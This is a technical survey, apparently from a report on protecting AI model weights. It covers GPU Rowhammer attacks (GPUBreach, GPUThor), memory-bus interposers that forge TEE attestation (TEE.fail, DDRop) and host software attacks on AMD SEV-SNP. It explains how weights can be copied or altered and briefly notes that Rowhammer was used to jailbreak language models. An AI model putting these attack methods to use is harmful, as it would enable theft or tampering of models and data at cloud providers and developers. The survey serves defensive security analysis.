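The attacker in this experiment altered weights without learning their values. For a developer worried about theft, this is a much smaller problem, because reloading the original file undoes the damage and a stolen copy can't be recalled. Undetected alteration can still be dangerous. Researchers have also used GPU Rowhammer to jailbreak language models, getting them to ignore their safety training.

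NVIDIA responded with a security notice in July 2025 that recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC). With ECC, the GPU stores extra bits alongside the data and uses them to repair a single wrong bit. On cards with GDDR memory, this takes up 6.25 percent of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10 percent, so some operators leave it off. The Toronto group found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

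### From one flipped bit to the whole card

In early April 2026, three teams published attacks that did far more with the same kind of bit flip. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) and *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) appeared first, followed by *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) on 3 April. All three attacks targeted the GPU's page tables.

Each program on a GPU has its own virtual addresses, which a page table translates into physical memory addresses. A program can reach only the memory that its page table points to, which separates one user from another. NVIDIA's GPUs keep the page tables in the same memory as users' data, so Rowhammer can change them too.

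According to Wan and colleagues, an attacker can gain read and write access to all of a GPU's memory, including other users' memory, by flipping a single bit in an entry of their own page table. The flip changes where the entry points. If it now points to another of the attacker's page tables, the attacker can write to that table like ordinary data and fill in any addresses they want.

The hard part is placing a page table on a weak cell. NVIDIA's driver puts page tables in regions of 2 MB, and the first region is far from users' data. The driver fills this region before taking another from the memory that users share. Filling it in the obvious way would need about 256 GB per new region, several times what an A6000 holds. Lin, Yan and colleagues reduced this to 1 GB. They also found that small delays showed when the driver had created a new region.

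All three attacks start from a GPU program run by an ordinary user without administrator rights. Wan and colleagues also found more than 1,100 bit flips on a GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop model, which showed that the problem was not confined to one expensive card.

### From the card to the server

A GPU can also read and write the server's main memory. Each page table entry has a field that shows whether an address is on the GPU or in main memory, and an attacker who controls the table can change that field too. The usual protection is the IOMMU, a unit that limits which parts of main memory a device may access. BIOS settings leave it off by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). With the IOMMU off, GDDRHammer and GeForge gave the attacker access to all of the server's main memory.

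GPUBreach also works with the IOMMU on. The GPU can then reach only the buffers that NVIDIA's driver shares with it, but the driver used values from those buffers without checking them. The researchers put a false length in one buffer, which made the driver overwrite part of its own memory and gave them root access, meaning full administrator control of the server. Every driver version they checked, from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, had the flaw. NVIDIA can fix it in software without changing the memory chips.

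An attacker who controls a low-privilege program with GPU access on a developer's server may be able to gain root access to the machine, even if the developer rents the whole GPU to keep other customers off it. On a server without confidential computing, an attacker with root access can read the model weights directly.

Lin, Yan and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, almost five months before publication, and then to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty, which seems low for an attack that gives the attacker control of a server. Their paper gives no date for a fix.

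### The weights that GPUBreach copied

GPUBreach is the clearest case so far of an attacker copying a language model's weights out of a GPU. The victim ran a model on the A6000 as a long-running service, and the attacker ran a program on the same card. Lin, Yan and colleagues tested models with about 7 billion parameters from four families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma). A complete dump of about 16 GB took a minute and a half. LeftoverLocals, by comparison, leaked a small fraction of a model's weights.

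The attacker gets a long run of unlabeled raw bytes. To identify the model, the researchers compared each layer's mean, standard deviation and share of zeros with those of known models. This took about 15 minutes and identified the right family every time. The paper reports similarity above 0.99 within a family, though its results include one Gemma version at 0.97. Some wrong matches also scored high (Mistral reached 0.94 against Llama 2), but the right family always scored higher.

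The researchers left recovering a working model from the dump to future work. All the models in the experiment were public, so they did not have to reconstruct an unknown architecture. The remaining work is unlikely to delay a capable thief for long, given the predictable memory layout that Jain and colleagues described, so a developer should treat the weights as stolen once someone has the dump.

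The attack worked only if the attacker shared the card with the victim, ECC was off, and the driver's unified memory feature, which moves data between CPU and GPU automatically, was available. NVIDIA disables that feature when several virtual machines take turns on one GPU, so the attack does not apply there. The programme committee that accepted the paper noted that it showed real bit flips and a full compromise on only one GPU. The researchers simulated the flips on two others, a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4.

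The same access let the researchers change a model's output without changing its weights. They altered one branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix arithmetic library, while it was in GPU memory. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57 and 80 percent to about 0.1 percent, the accuracy of random guessing among a thousand classes. Checking the weights against a known hash would not have detected the change.

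They also stole private keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. A key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and the attack captured it in 44 of 1,000 runs.

### GPUThor and the limits of ECC

ECC blocked all four of these attacks because they produced so few flips that two rarely fell close together. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame this limitation. Earlier attacks had spent as many activations on decoy rows as on the rows that do the damage. The Toronto group found that the GPU sometimes merges repeated requests for the same row, which had hindered attempts to activate the damaging rows more intensively. They also found that the memory's built-in defence acts much less often than researchers had assumed. Using these findings, they could activate the damaging rows up to 6.6 times as intensively.

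GPUThor reports an increase in bit flips of up to 23,500 times, but that figure compares its results on an A5000 with GPUHammer's on an A6000. On the A6000 alone, GPUThor produced about 7,000 times as many flips as GPUHammer and 150 times as many as GDDRHammer. Its rate on the A5000, about 378,000 flips per gigabyte, is roughly two-thirds of the 550,000 that researchers have reached on CPU memory.

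NVIDIA does not publish its ECC method, so the researchers inferred it from the errors they caused. It appears to protect each block of 16 bytes with one extra byte. The GPU can correct one flipped bit in a block, and can detect two but not correct them. Three flipped bits can look like one, in which case the GPU changes a fourth bit that was correct and continues with the wrong data.

With ECC on, the researchers attacked four banks of an A6000 and caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, plus one that it missed. Each detected error shuts down everything running on the card until someone resets it. The attack caused roughly one an hour, which would make it an effective way to disrupt a service. The GPU also keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an error, so programs can use the corrupted data before the shutdown. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in a part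 of a page table entry suitable for the attack. If the IOMMU was off, 10 milliseconds was more than enough time to gain root access to the server.

The missed error was worse because the card did not shut down. It gave the researchers root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on. The result comes from one error on one card, so it shows that the two protections can fail together but is weak evidence of how often they would. The attack took about four days to prepare and under two minutes to carry out. An administrator who monitors the card's error counts might notice the preparation, though the count of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

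The researchers do not report copying weights with ECC on, though root access would have let them.

| Attack | Cards on which bits flipped | Flips per GB on the A6000 | With the IOMMU on | With ECC on | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Unaffected, since it stays in GPU memory | Blocked | Altered |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | No takeover of the server | Blocked | Within reach |
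| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 | No takeover of the server | Blocked | Within reach |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Root access | Blocked | Copied |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Root access | Root access, shown on the A6000 | Within reach |

The group told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon. NVIDIA asked the group to delay public disclosure until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice. The press had reported the attack by 7 September. Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, remarked that NVIDIA had spent a year presenting ECC as the answer to such attacks.

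ECC is still worth enabling. It blocks the older attacks, and on the A6000 it lengthened an attack from about a minute to days. Some customers cannot enable it, though. The researchers rented their A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards from a cloud provider that gave them no way to do so.

A notice cannot repair memory chips already in use. The researchers recommend stronger error correction and better tracking of activations, which would mostly require new hardware. NVIDIA could sooner change its driver to keep page tables physically apart from users' data, as Lin, Yan and colleagues had suggested. This would make it much harder for an attacker to take over a page table, but it would not stop them from flipping bits in another user's model weights.

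### What is known about HBM

The most valuable models run on data-centre GPUs with HBM, not on an A6000, which has room for about 47 GB of users' data. There is little evidence on whether those data-centre GPUs are vulnerable. Lin, Qu and colleagues tried GPUThor on one card with HBM, an A30, and saw no bit flips. They also saw none on several newer or different cards with GDDR memory, including the L4, the L40 and the RTX 4090. On each card, they tested 1 GB of memory with patterns they had developed for the A6000 and its relatives. They suggest that these cards may not be vulnerable, or that their built-in defences may work differently and require a more sophisticated attack.

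The H100's HBM3 memory also has error correction inside the chips. *GPU Memory Exploits*, an unofficial copy of the GDDRHammer and GeForge web page, says this likely hides single bit flips on the A100 and H100, but patterns that flip several bits at once might get past it. Attacks on CPU memory have already done so. According to Lin, Yan and colleagues, NVIDIA's notice suggests that Rowhammer may affect several generations of its GPUs, including Hopper, the H100's generation.

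Nobody has published a Rowhammer attack on the memory of an H100, but one negative result on an older, smaller card does not show that the H100 is immune. GPUThor is a reason for caution, because it showed that the low number of bit flips on GDDR6, which for more than a year had seemed to be a property of the memory, was due to limitations of the attacks.

### Whether confidential mode would have helped

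Nobody has tested any of these attacks against confidential mode. The cards on which the attacks flipped bits do not have this mode, and Lin, Yan and colleagues list its effect on GPUBreach as unknown. The analysis below is inferred from how the mode works.

Confidential mode would probably have stopped another customer from stealing weights in the way GPUBreach demonstrated. The mode assigns only whole GPUs, so the attacker could not have run a program on the victim's card. Renting a whole GPU without confidential mode would have given the same protection. This also applies to GPUHammer, and to the other attacks when they target another customer on the same card.

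Confidential mode would help much less against a hostile program inside the same CVM. That program may use the GPU legitimately, and the unified memory feature that GPUBreach needs is available in confidential mode. The NVIDIA driver also runs inside the CVM, so an attacker who could take over the driver, as GPUBreach did on the A6000, would control the CVM, where the weights are in plaintext. Confidential mode encrypts many of the messages between the GPU and the driver, which might block the takeover. Attestation would not reveal the attack, because the chips would be genuine and the firmware approved.

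A malicious host is in a weaker position than either, because it cannot start its own programs on a GPU in confidential mode and would have to find another way to activate the memory rows quickly enough to flip bits. On the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which encrypts its external memory, a flipped bit should also decrypt to something unpredictable, so the attacker could not easily choose where a page table entry points. The attacker might still damage a model, since encryption alone does not prevent changes to the data.

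### Attacks through the management processor

An attacker can also attack a GPU server from below the operating system. Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators change settings, monitor the hardware and install firmware even when the server is off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and wrote nine working exploits. NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet of servers.

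On 29 October 2026 the firmware security company Eclypsium published a demonstration it had produced with NVIDIA. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) presents it as showing how a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it. Eclypsium sells products that look for such compromises, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but NVIDIA's participation makes the demonstration harder to dismiss.

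Garland's claim is about changing what a model does, and it is not evidence that anyone copied one. But changing and copying a model are more closely linked here than in GPUHammer, where Rowhammer lets an attacker change memory that they cannot read. A processor on a network card or elsewhere in the server normally reaches main memory over the PCIe link, and a device that can write to a region of that memory can often read it too. The IOMMU controls which regions each device can access. If it is off, these processors may be able to read or change weights that pass through main memory on their way to the GPU.

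Confidential computing should protect against much of this because it treats the BMC and the network card as part of the untrusted host, though this is again an inference. An attacker who controls the BMC might instead try to turn off confidential mode or install altered GPU firmware. The GPU's attestation report should then fail the key broker's checks, so the weights would stay encrypted.

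## Memory-bus devices and stolen attestation keys, 2024 to September 2026

A key broker can withhold the weights from a tampered server only if the attacker cannot forge the server's attestation report. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted the key used to sign those reports from a fully updated Intel server, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They intercepted traffic on the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory modules. The traffic was encrypted, but Intel's chosen form of encryption still leaked information about the data.

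### Why server memory lost its freshness check

Intel's first version of SGX, for PCs, protected data on the memory bus very well. *SecScale* (2024) describes how it worked. The processor kept a counter for each block of memory and used it in the encryption, so the same data looked different each time the processor wrote it. The counters were stored in ordinary memory, so the processor arranged them in a tree in which each node protected the ones below it, and kept the root on the chip. If an attacker put an old block back, its counter no longer matched the tree and the processor rejected the block, a protection called freshness.

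The tree grew and took longer to check as it protected more memory, which is why protected memory on PCs stopped at 128 or 256 MB. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why the company dropped the tree for servers. Each extra level covered eight times as much memory but also used memory and added traffic on the bus. At that rate, going from 256 MB to 512 GB would have taken four more levels.

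Intel instead adopted AES-XTS, a standard encryption method that uses no counters and adds only a small delay to each access. Protected memory rose to 512 GB per processor, or 1 TB on a two-processor server, according to Intel's support pages. Even a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB, more than fifty times the old limit, so confidential computing for AI would hardly be practical without a change like this.

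Johnson and colleagues were open about what Intel gave up. The new scheme could not detect altered or replayed data if the attacker had physical access. It kept data secret only from someone who sees the ciphertext once, and not from someone who watches it change. Intel (2026) publishes much the same assessment for its current server processors:

| Does the encryption prevent | Software attacks | Physical attacks, default mode | Physical attacks, stronger mode |
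|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Altering data | Yes | No | Partly |
| Replaying old data | Yes | No | No |

The default mode is called logical integrity. The stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, stores a short tag with each 64-byte line of memory so that the processor can detect changes to it. The tag takes up space otherwise used for error correction, so the server becomes somewhat less reliable. AMD's SEV-SNP has no freshness check either.

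### What repeated ciphertext gives away

AES-XTS is deterministic. With a given key, the same 16 bytes at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. Suppose a CVM stores the answer to some question at one address and updates it twice. Someone tapping the bus might see this (the ciphertexts are invented and shortened):

| Write | Plaintext | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|---|
| First | no | 4c91 |
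| Second | yes | e70a |
| Third | no | 4c91 |

The observer cannot decrypt anything, but can tell that the third answer equals the first. If the observer learns some other way that the first answer was "no", they also know the third. Over time the observer can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings for that address. Each address needs its own dictionary, because "no" has a different ciphertext at a different address. *HyperTheft* used the same property of AMD's encryption in 2024, when the host could still read a CVM's ciphertext through software.

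A dictionary is of little use for most data because there are too many possible values, but signing software is an exception. With ECDSA, as in TPM-FAIL, anyone who learns the secret number k behind one signature can calculate the private key. To sign, the software multiplies a point on a curve by k. It usually prepares a small table of multiples, then works through k a few bits at a time, copying the matching entry into a working area.

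If the software handles four bits of k at a time, the table has only 16 entries. An observer who can recognise those 16 values by their ciphertexts sees which one the software uses at each step. Each one reveals four bits, so 64 steps reveal a 256-bit k. The October 2025 attack required observing just one signing operation. Code that takes the same time for every k protects against timing attacks, but it does not help here because the data in memory still varies with k.

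Programmers could add random values to sensitive data before it goes to memory. Intel warns that doing this just once only enlarges the attacker's dictionary. The random value has to change with every write, and it must be stored. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes one proposal that adds a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data, which would double the memory needed.

The weights would be very hard to read from a dictionary. A 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights. Even if each weight had only a thousand likely values, the block would have 10²⁴ possible contents, and the observer would need to have already seen the right one at the same address. This is arithmetic, not an experimental result, but it suggests that a thief would target the key instead.

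### BadRAM, Battering RAM and WireTap

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues had already tapped the memory bus of an SGX machine. They showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that SGX left memory addresses unencrypted, so an observer could follow which parts of memory a program used. But Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, put the cost of such earlier equipment at about $170,000. Companies that relied on TEEs often argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory.

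BadRAM, which researchers at KU Leuven and elsewhere published in December 2024, needed no device on the bus. When a server starts, the processor reads each memory module's size and layout from a small chip on the module. BadRAM falsified this information so that two addresses led to the same memory cell. The attacker could then use the second address to bypass the rules protecting the first. KU Leuven notes that Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, which HEAL Security's *New Battering RAM Attack Bypasses Latest Defenses on Intel and AMD* describes as stricter checks at start-up.

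In autumn 2025 the KU Leuven team bypassed those checks with Battering RAM, an interposer for older DDR4 memory that costs less than $50. It behaves normally while the server starts, then creates the duplicate addresses. Johnson and colleagues had conceded in 2021 that Intel could not add hardware to detect one kind of duplicate address on a running machine, so the company checked for it only at start-up. Battering RAM let the researchers read and write SGX enclave memory in plaintext and falsify the attestation of AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. SGX is especially exposed because all enclaves on a server share one memory key, so ciphertext moved from one enclave to another still decrypts correctly.

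WireTap, from the Georgia Tech and Purdue group, appeared at about the same time. It also worked on DDR4 but only listened to the bus. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers used a set-up costing about $1,000 to build a dictionary, as described above, and extract an SGX attestation key from a machine in fully trusted status.

Intel answered both attacks in one notice. It pointed out that the 2021 paper had already excluded them from what the encryption protects against, and it did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier that companies use to track vulnerabilities. A security team that works through lists of CVEs could therefore miss both attacks. Intel also recommended cryptographic integrity mode as extra protection against duplicate addresses. But it lists that mode for fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models, while the attacks worked on third-generation servers.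 The owner of an affected server would have to replace it to follow this advice.

### TEE.fail: keys from fully updated machines

On 28 October 2025 the Georgia Tech and Purdue group published TEE.fail, which, unlike the earlier attacks, works on DDR5 memory. Confidential GPU servers mostly use DDR5 with TDX or recent versions of SEV-SNP, so developers with newer servers could no longer dismiss these attacks.

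Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts bought on online marketplaces. They recorded the signals with a logic analyser that was cheap because it was outdated, and that was not designed for this purpose. It could follow only one memory channel, but Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels in total, to enable SGX or TDX. The researchers therefore modified the server's operating system to send the data they wanted through the channel they were watching. They also had to force that data out of the processor's caches and control the enclave's execution precisely enough to record at the right moment. The attack thus needs full control of the host's software and a device inside the server, both of which a malicious operator has.

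The researchers targeted the Provisioning Certification Enclave, a small Intel-signed program that holds the processor's Provisioning Certification Key. Both SGX and TDX depend on this program, so extracting its key broke attestation for both. The researchers could then create their own attestation keys, certify them with the extracted key, and sign any report they liked on any computer.

The machine the researchers took the key from had the status "UpToDate". In the SGX.Fail cases, the machines had known flaws, so a strict verifier with current information could have refused them, but it would have had no such grounds to refuse this one. Intel told the researchers that microcode cannot change how the memory encryption works, so TCB recovery cannot provide a repaired version. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected platforms as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors,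 which were the company's current server range.

Chuang and colleagues tried the forged reports on real systems. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX so that participants don't have to trust whoever runs its servers. The researchers showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected.

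They also attacked Secret Network, the blockchain from which other researchers had obtained a master secret in 2022. They took a node's private key directly from its enclave by watching the memory bus, without attacking attestation, and used it to get the network's master key. Protecting the attestation key better would not be enough, because the same method works on other keys that a program uses inside a TEE.

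On AMD, the researchers extracted a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running in a CVM on a Zen 5 processor. These processors have a feature called Ciphertext Hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory. It blocks the method that *HyperTheft* used, but someone tapping the bus can read the ciphertext without requesting it through the processor. The extracted key belonged to software inside the CVM and was not AMD's attestation key, so the result is narrower than the one for Intel. Extracting a key this way would still be serious for a CVM that handles the key to a model's weights.

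### The borrowed GPU report

Schneier's post credits TEE.fail with defeating the latest TEE protections of all three chipmakers, but in NVIDIA's case the researchers presented a genuine report from a confidential GPU in a different computer as if the GPU were their own. They did not extract an NVIDIA key or read GPU memory.

This worked because the GPU's report was not bound to the CVM using it. The report shows that a real NVIDIA GPU is running approved firmware in confidential mode somewhere, but does not identify the virtual machine connected to that GPU. Normally this gap does little harm, because the approved software in the CVM opens its own secure session with the GPU and requests the report from that same GPU. The verifier relies on the CPU's attestation to confirm that the CVM is running this software. Once the researchers could forge that attestation, they could run any software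 and submit any GPU report they could obtain.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications in TDX. They ran two applications without any TEE protection, and both still passed NVIDIA's attestation. One was a tool for hosting Jupyter notebooks (interactive documents that contain code), and the other was a front end for a language model. A user of that language model would have had good reason to believe that nobody else could read the conversation.

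### What this would do to a broker holding weights

Chuang and colleagues describe no experiments involving a broker that holds the key to encrypted weights, so what follows is an inference from their results.

The attacker uses an ordinary computer to ask the broker for the decryption key and receives a challenge. The attacker writes a TDX report that contains this challenge, the hash of the developer's approved software and the latest firmware version, and signs it with an attestation key that Intel's certificates appear to support. The report then passes all four of the broker's usual checks. If the broker also expects the report to contain a key for the encrypted channel, the attacker includes one of their own. For the GPU report, the attacker forwards one from a genuine GPU elsewhere. The broker then sends the decryption key through the encrypted channel to the attacker's computer.

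The attacker also needs the encrypted weights file and a way to reach the broker, which a stranger with a server at home would lack. The cloud company, which the broker was supposed to protect the weights from, has both because it stores the file and runs the machines that normally send requests.

Guards at the data centre don't prevent this attack, because the attestation key can come from any suitable Intel server, including one the attacker bought and opened at home. If the broker accepts every genuine, patched Intel processor, its security depends on the physical protection of every such processor. The broker can avoid this by accepting only specific machines. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to do so, or to check that a machine is in a trusted data centre.

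The theft would be hard to discover, because the broker's log would look normal and nobody would have tampered with the developer's own servers. Intel could revoke the leaked key if it learned which one it was, but the thief has no reason to reveal the theft.

### DDRop: a device that makes writes disappear

All of TEE.fail's results came from passively observing the memory bus. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented an interposer that changes the contents of DDR5 memory. The researchers, from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google, list parts costing $159 per device when building ten. That excludes assembly and the considerable design work, but they have published the design.

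DDR5 sends addresses in a different form from DDR4, which makes Battering RAM's duplicate addresses impractical. DDRop instead makes the memory module reject a write as faulty and blocks the error signal, so the processor does not detect that the write failed. The old data stays in place. It still decrypts normally because it was validly encrypted when the processor wrote it, and without a freshness check the processor cannot detect that it is out of date.

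Intel TDX encrypts its page tables and lets only trusted Intel firmware change them. When the firmware sets up a new table, it first fills it with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the table keeps data that the attacker prepared earlier. The attacker's own CVM can then reach any address in the server's memory. Unlike the Rowhammer attacks on GPU page tables, this step works every time.

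The researchers used that access for two attacks. In the first, they switched a victim's CVM into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. The debug setting is encrypted under a key the attacker does not have, so whatever the attacker writes there decrypts to random bits, and each attempt has a 50 percent chance of turning debug mode on. The host can then copy the CVM's memory in plaintext and restore the original setting. The victim keeps running, and its attestation looks normal.

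The published case studies do not involve an AI model. But on a server with a confidential GPU, the memory that the host copies could include the weights while they are loading, and probably the key that decrypts them. A developer should therefore assume that this attack could expose the weights, even though nobody has shown it.

The second attack forges attestation without stealing a key. The attacker starts a CVM with any software, then overwrites the stored hash of that software with the hash of an approved image. When the CVM requests a report, Intel's firmware issues a valid report containing the false hash. A key broker would see a genuine, patched processor apparently running the developer's code.

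A broker that accepts only listed machines could stop someone with a key from an unlisted server, but not someone who has put an interposer in a listed server, because the report does come from a listed machine. That attacker has to get the interposer into that particular server, so guards and locks matter much more than they do against a key stolen elsewhere.

Cryptographic integrity mode blocks the debug-mode attack but not the forged hash. The debug-mode attack has to write data under the wrong key, which the mode's tags reveal. The forged hash belongs to the attacker's own CVM, which is under the attacker's own key, so changes to it carry valid tags. The mode is still worth having, partly because Intel says it improves protection against Rowhammer, but developers should not treat it as a fix.

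DDRop affects AMD less. It can interfere with a CVM under SEV-SNP, but the researchers claim forged attestation only for Intel TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* also calls the impact on AMD more limited. Choosing AMD on this basis alone would be unwise, because SEV-SNP lacks the same freshness check and Battering RAM had already falsified its attestation on older servers.

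| Interposer | Memory | Cost | What it does | Result on Intel | Result on AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects addresses | Reading and writing SGX memory | Falsified SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Listens | SGX attestation key | None reported |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Listens | Key behind SGX and TDX attestation | A signing key from inside a CVM |
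| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Drops writes | TDX memory read in default mode; forged software hash in both modes | Interference with a CVM |

DDRop is also harder to notice than TEE.fail, which had to slow the memory bus so that its old logic analyser could keep up. An operator might spot that slowdown, but DDRop runs at full speed. Someone can install it in minutes on a single visit, and the attacker does the rest through software. Requiring a faster bus, which had been suggested as a defence against WireTap, would do nothing against a device like this.

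### Should physical attacks count?

Intel and AMD responded similarly to all of these interposers. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel said TEE.fail does not change its earlier position. Both companies also said DDRop is outside their threat models.

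There is a reasonable case for this. Server TEEs are designed for data centres, where the operator provides fences, guards and cameras. A processor cannot easily protect wires and memory modules outside its package. Rob Stubbs, commenting under Schneier's post, argued that this would take anti-tamper mechanisms like those in hardware security modules, the specialised, expensive devices that banks use to store keys. He saw the main benefits of TEEs as protection from malicious code on the same machine and proof of what software is running. Most attackers will never have physical access to the server. If Intel had kept the old counters and tree, the strongly protected memory might have been too small to be useful.

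Critics reply, as Schneier had about TEE.fail, that customers buy a TEE to exclude the operator. Chuang and colleagues describe an "unsettling gap" between what vendors promise and how people use their chips, since many applications adopt TEEs so that they need not trust the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues list some of the ways an attacker could get to a server: a technician or contractor may have access to the racks, someone may plant the interposer or swap in a modified memory module while the server is in transit, or law enforcement or a government may compel the operator to allow access.

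Soldering the memory to the motherboard would make an interposer harder to fit. Another commenter under Schneier's post objected that a remote customer has no reasonable way to verify that a server has soldered memory. The customer would again have to trust the operator's word.

Both sides are right about different claims. Intel has said since 2021 that its server encryption does not withstand this kind of attack, so the interposers did not disprove any promise in its technical papers. But the Confidential Computing Consortium's general description of confidential computing and NVIDIA's goals for the H100 both cover attackers who listen to a bus. A developer who tells the public that even the operator cannot read the weights is making this broader claim, which the chipmakers do not back.

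The need to put a device in the server excludes more attackers than critics sometimes acknowledge, because TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the host's software. At a large cloud company, different people probably manage the hypervisor and open the racks, so one dishonest employee might not be able to carry out either attack alone. The company itself could still take the weights by directing both groups.

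### The developer's building and other people's

A developer that keeps its servers in its own building chooses the guards, inspects the servers when they arrive and decides who may open them. It can also record every processor it owns and set the broker to accept only those, which protects against keys stolen from other people's machines. The TEE then protects the weights from network intruders and the developer's own administrators, as long as they cannot get to the hardware. The developer still faces risks from its own technicians and from tampering before delivery. It can reduce the risk from technicians by requiring two people to be present whenever someone opens a server.

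In a rented data centre, the guards and technicians work for the host. Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to understand the physical protection of the platform behind it, and suggests that owners identify which platforms they control. This identification helps the developer learn whose building the server is in, but the developer still has to trust the owner. An audit can show that the host limits who enters the server room, but not that nobody fitted a device the size of a memory module to one server among thousands. The developer can fairly claim that the TEE protects against other customers and remote administrators, but should not claim that it protects against the host as a company.

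If a server is in a foreign country, that country's government may be able to order the host to open it and keep quiet about it. The falling price of interposers makes little difference to a government, which could have afforded the $170,000 set-up. It matters much more for criminal groups and disgruntled employees, who now need a few hundred dollars and a published design. RAND's SL4 requires a TEE with protection against physical attack. According to Intel's own table, its server processors provide that only in part, so the rest has to come from the security of the building, whose owner the foreign government may be able to compel.

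## Software attacks by a malicious cloud host, 2023 to November 2026

A malicious host can attack a CVM without opening the server because it already controls the hypervisor and the boot firmware. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly used that control to read or alter CVMs through software alone. AMD's threat model includes a hostile hypervisor, so the company normally gives software attacks CVE numbers and issues fixes. By contrast, it declines to fix a physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, as it has in other bulletins.

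Most published software attacks target AMD's SEV-SNP rather than Intel's TDX. These attacks matter for model weights because NVIDIA's confidential GPUs can run with AMD processors, and Google's confidential TPU does run with them.

### CacheWarp and Heracles

A processor keeps the newest version of its data in caches and writes it to memory later. The INVD instruction empties the caches without writing anything back. In 2023, researchers from the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany and Graz University of Technology found that a host could use INVD to make a CVM lose its latest changes and continue with old values from memory. They used this attack, which The Hacker News reported under the name CacheWarp (CVE-2023-20592), to break into CVMs and gain administrator rights. DDRop later caused a similar loss of freshness but needed an interposer.

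*Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) shows how a malicious host can learn what is in a confidential virtual machine's memory. The host can have a page of that memory moved to another address, where the same data gets a new ciphertext. If the attacker knows the ciphertext that a guess would produce at that address, a match confirms the guess. The researchers leaked kernel memory, keys and passwords this way. The attack depends on reading ciphertext, so AMD's Ciphertext Hiding feature should block it.

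### StackWarp: shifting the stack pointer

A running program keeps its working values, and the place to return to after each subtask, in an area of memory called the stack. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position. AMD's processors have a circuit, the stack engine, that speeds up changes to this pointer.

Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found in *StackWarp* that a host can shift a program's stack pointer inside a CVM by disrupting the processor's stack engine. Many processor cores run two threads at once on shared circuits. The host runs its own thread beside the CVM's and changes an undocumented control bit. The program may then read a neighbouring value instead of the one it stored, and a well-timed error during a password check can let the attacker in. Memory encryption does not prevent the attack because the host never has to decrypt anything.

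According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), StackWarp can bypass OpenSSH's password login and the password prompt of sudo, the Linux command for running programs as administrator. It can also run code in the confidential virtual machine's kernel, the core of its operating system, and recover a 2048-bit RSA private key from a single faulty signature.

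One bad signature can be enough because RSA software usually calculates a signature s in two halves, one for each of the secret primes p and q. If an error spoils only the half for q, then

gcd(s^e − m, N) = p

where N = p × q and e make up the public key, m is the encoded message and gcd is the greatest common divisor. Cryptographers have known about this weakness since the 1990s, and a host that can disturb a calculation inside the CVM can take advantage of it.

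CISPA announced StackWarp on 15 January 2026 and listed every AMD generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. AMD had already released microcode in July and October 2025, though it planned to release firmware for some embedded processors in April 2026. AMD rated the flaw (CVE-2025-29943) medium, at 4.6 out of 10. Such scores tend to be lower when the attacker must already be an administrator, but a CVM is supposed to keep out malicious administrators. A security team that installs patches in order of score could therefore patch StackWarp late.

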